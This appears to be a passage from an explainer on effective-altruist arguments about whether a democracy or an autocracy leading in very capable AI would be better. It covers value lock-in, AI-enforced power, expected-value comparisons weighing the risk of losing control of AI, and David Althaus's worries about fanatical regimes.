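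Many regimes have softened. Taiwan, which has much the same cultural inheritance as the mainland, ended 38 years of martial law in 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. China itself is far freer than it was under Mao. But Xi Jinping has tightened the Party's control since 2012, and North Korea is as harsh under its third ruler as under its first.

This history is limited evidence, because softening has usually depended on new leaders, disobedient officials and better examples abroad, and AI could take these away. If China's political system opened up before it had very capable AI, there would be little to worry about. If the AI came first, we might learn very little from the record of regimes that had to rely on human soldiers.

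Some effective altruists think that permanence could make a regime gentler. A government that knew nobody could overthrow it would have less to fear from protests and critical articles, so it might allow them. That is possible, but leaders often suppress criticism that doesn't threaten them, because they dislike it or believe it is wrong. Freedom to criticise a government that no criticism can change is also worth less than the freedom people have in a democracy.

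### Democracies can lock things in too

Democracies sometimes deliberately protect values from change. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity, because its drafters remembered how the Nazis had come to power. But the American constitution of 1787 protected the slave trade, by forbidding any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. If its drafters had been able to make an AI enforce their values forever, they might have made slavery permanent.

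An elected leader might also use AI to hold power without elections. 80,000 Hours lists the collapse of a democracy as one of the main routes to lock-in. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and members of parliament got past them and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. Autonomous weapons that followed the president's orders might have kept the members out.

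The democracy leading in AI could fall in the same way, so vD should be lower than 1. If it had a 10% chance of ending in a locked-in dictatorship worth 0.2, vD would be 0.92. With a 50% risk of losing control under the democracy, the autocracy with a vA of 0.6 would then be better if its own risk were below 23%, instead of 17%. This slightly strengthens the case for the autocracy, but the two futures would be equally good only if a coup were much more likely.

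Democracies also have an advantage against permanent lock-in that doesn't depend on wise voters. Their leaders leave office regularly, so a leader who wanted to take over permanently would have only a few years to build an obedient army of machines, while rivals, judges and officers could see it happening. Very fast progress in AI would shrink that advantage.

### What an authoritarian-led future would be worth

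People disagree about vA even when they agree about what would happen. Someone who cares mainly about people's health, safety and prosperity might put it close to 1. Very capable AI could make almost everyone rich, and most people in China today live far better than their grandparents did. On this view, the loss of elections and a free press would be a real but moderate harm, and the difference between the two futures would be small compared with the harm of losing control of AI.

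Others think that most of the value of the future depends on people continuing to change their minds about right and wrong. Campaigners who could speak and organise helped to end slavery and win votes for women, and future generations may find that something we accept today is just as bad. A country with fixed values would never make such discoveries, however rich it was. If most of the possible value depends on them, vA could be 0.1 or less for a locked-in regime, even if its citizens were content. This argument also applies to any democracy that fixed its present values permanently.

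Some futures could be worse than no future at all. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a collection of online forum posts, Althaus worries about fanatical ideologies, which forbid doubt and may treat the suffering of enemies as good. Fanatics with very capable AI might refuse to let it correct their beliefs and instead use it to remake the world to fit those beliefs. In a pilot survey he ran, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners, and many people with such views live in democracies.

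Althaus also doubts that other countries would unite against a totalitarian power, because autocracies often cooperate. He notes that autocracies have perhaps 20 to 25% of the world economy, and thinks one or more of them could end up with a lasting share of the future without ruling all of it. He puts the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime gets such a share and causes suffering on a vast scale at perhaps more than 1%. But he thinks most people in today's China are probably doing fairly well, apart from political prisoners and the Uyghurs, so his worst case doesn't describe the present Chinese government.

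If vA were below zero, greater safety would make an authoritarian lead worse. With a vA of −0.5, the expected value of the future would be −0.45 under a regime with a 10% chance of losing control and −0.05 under one with a 90% chance. Almost nobody who compares Washington with Beijing argues that the Party's rule would be worse than extinction, but the possibility matters if a more brutal regime comes to power later.

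The value also depends on who is judging. A Party official might put China's future at 1 and America's at 0.6, citing mass shootings, racism and foreign wars. The same formula would then give the opposite answer. Even if China had a 20% chance of losing control and the United States had none, he would still want China to lead.
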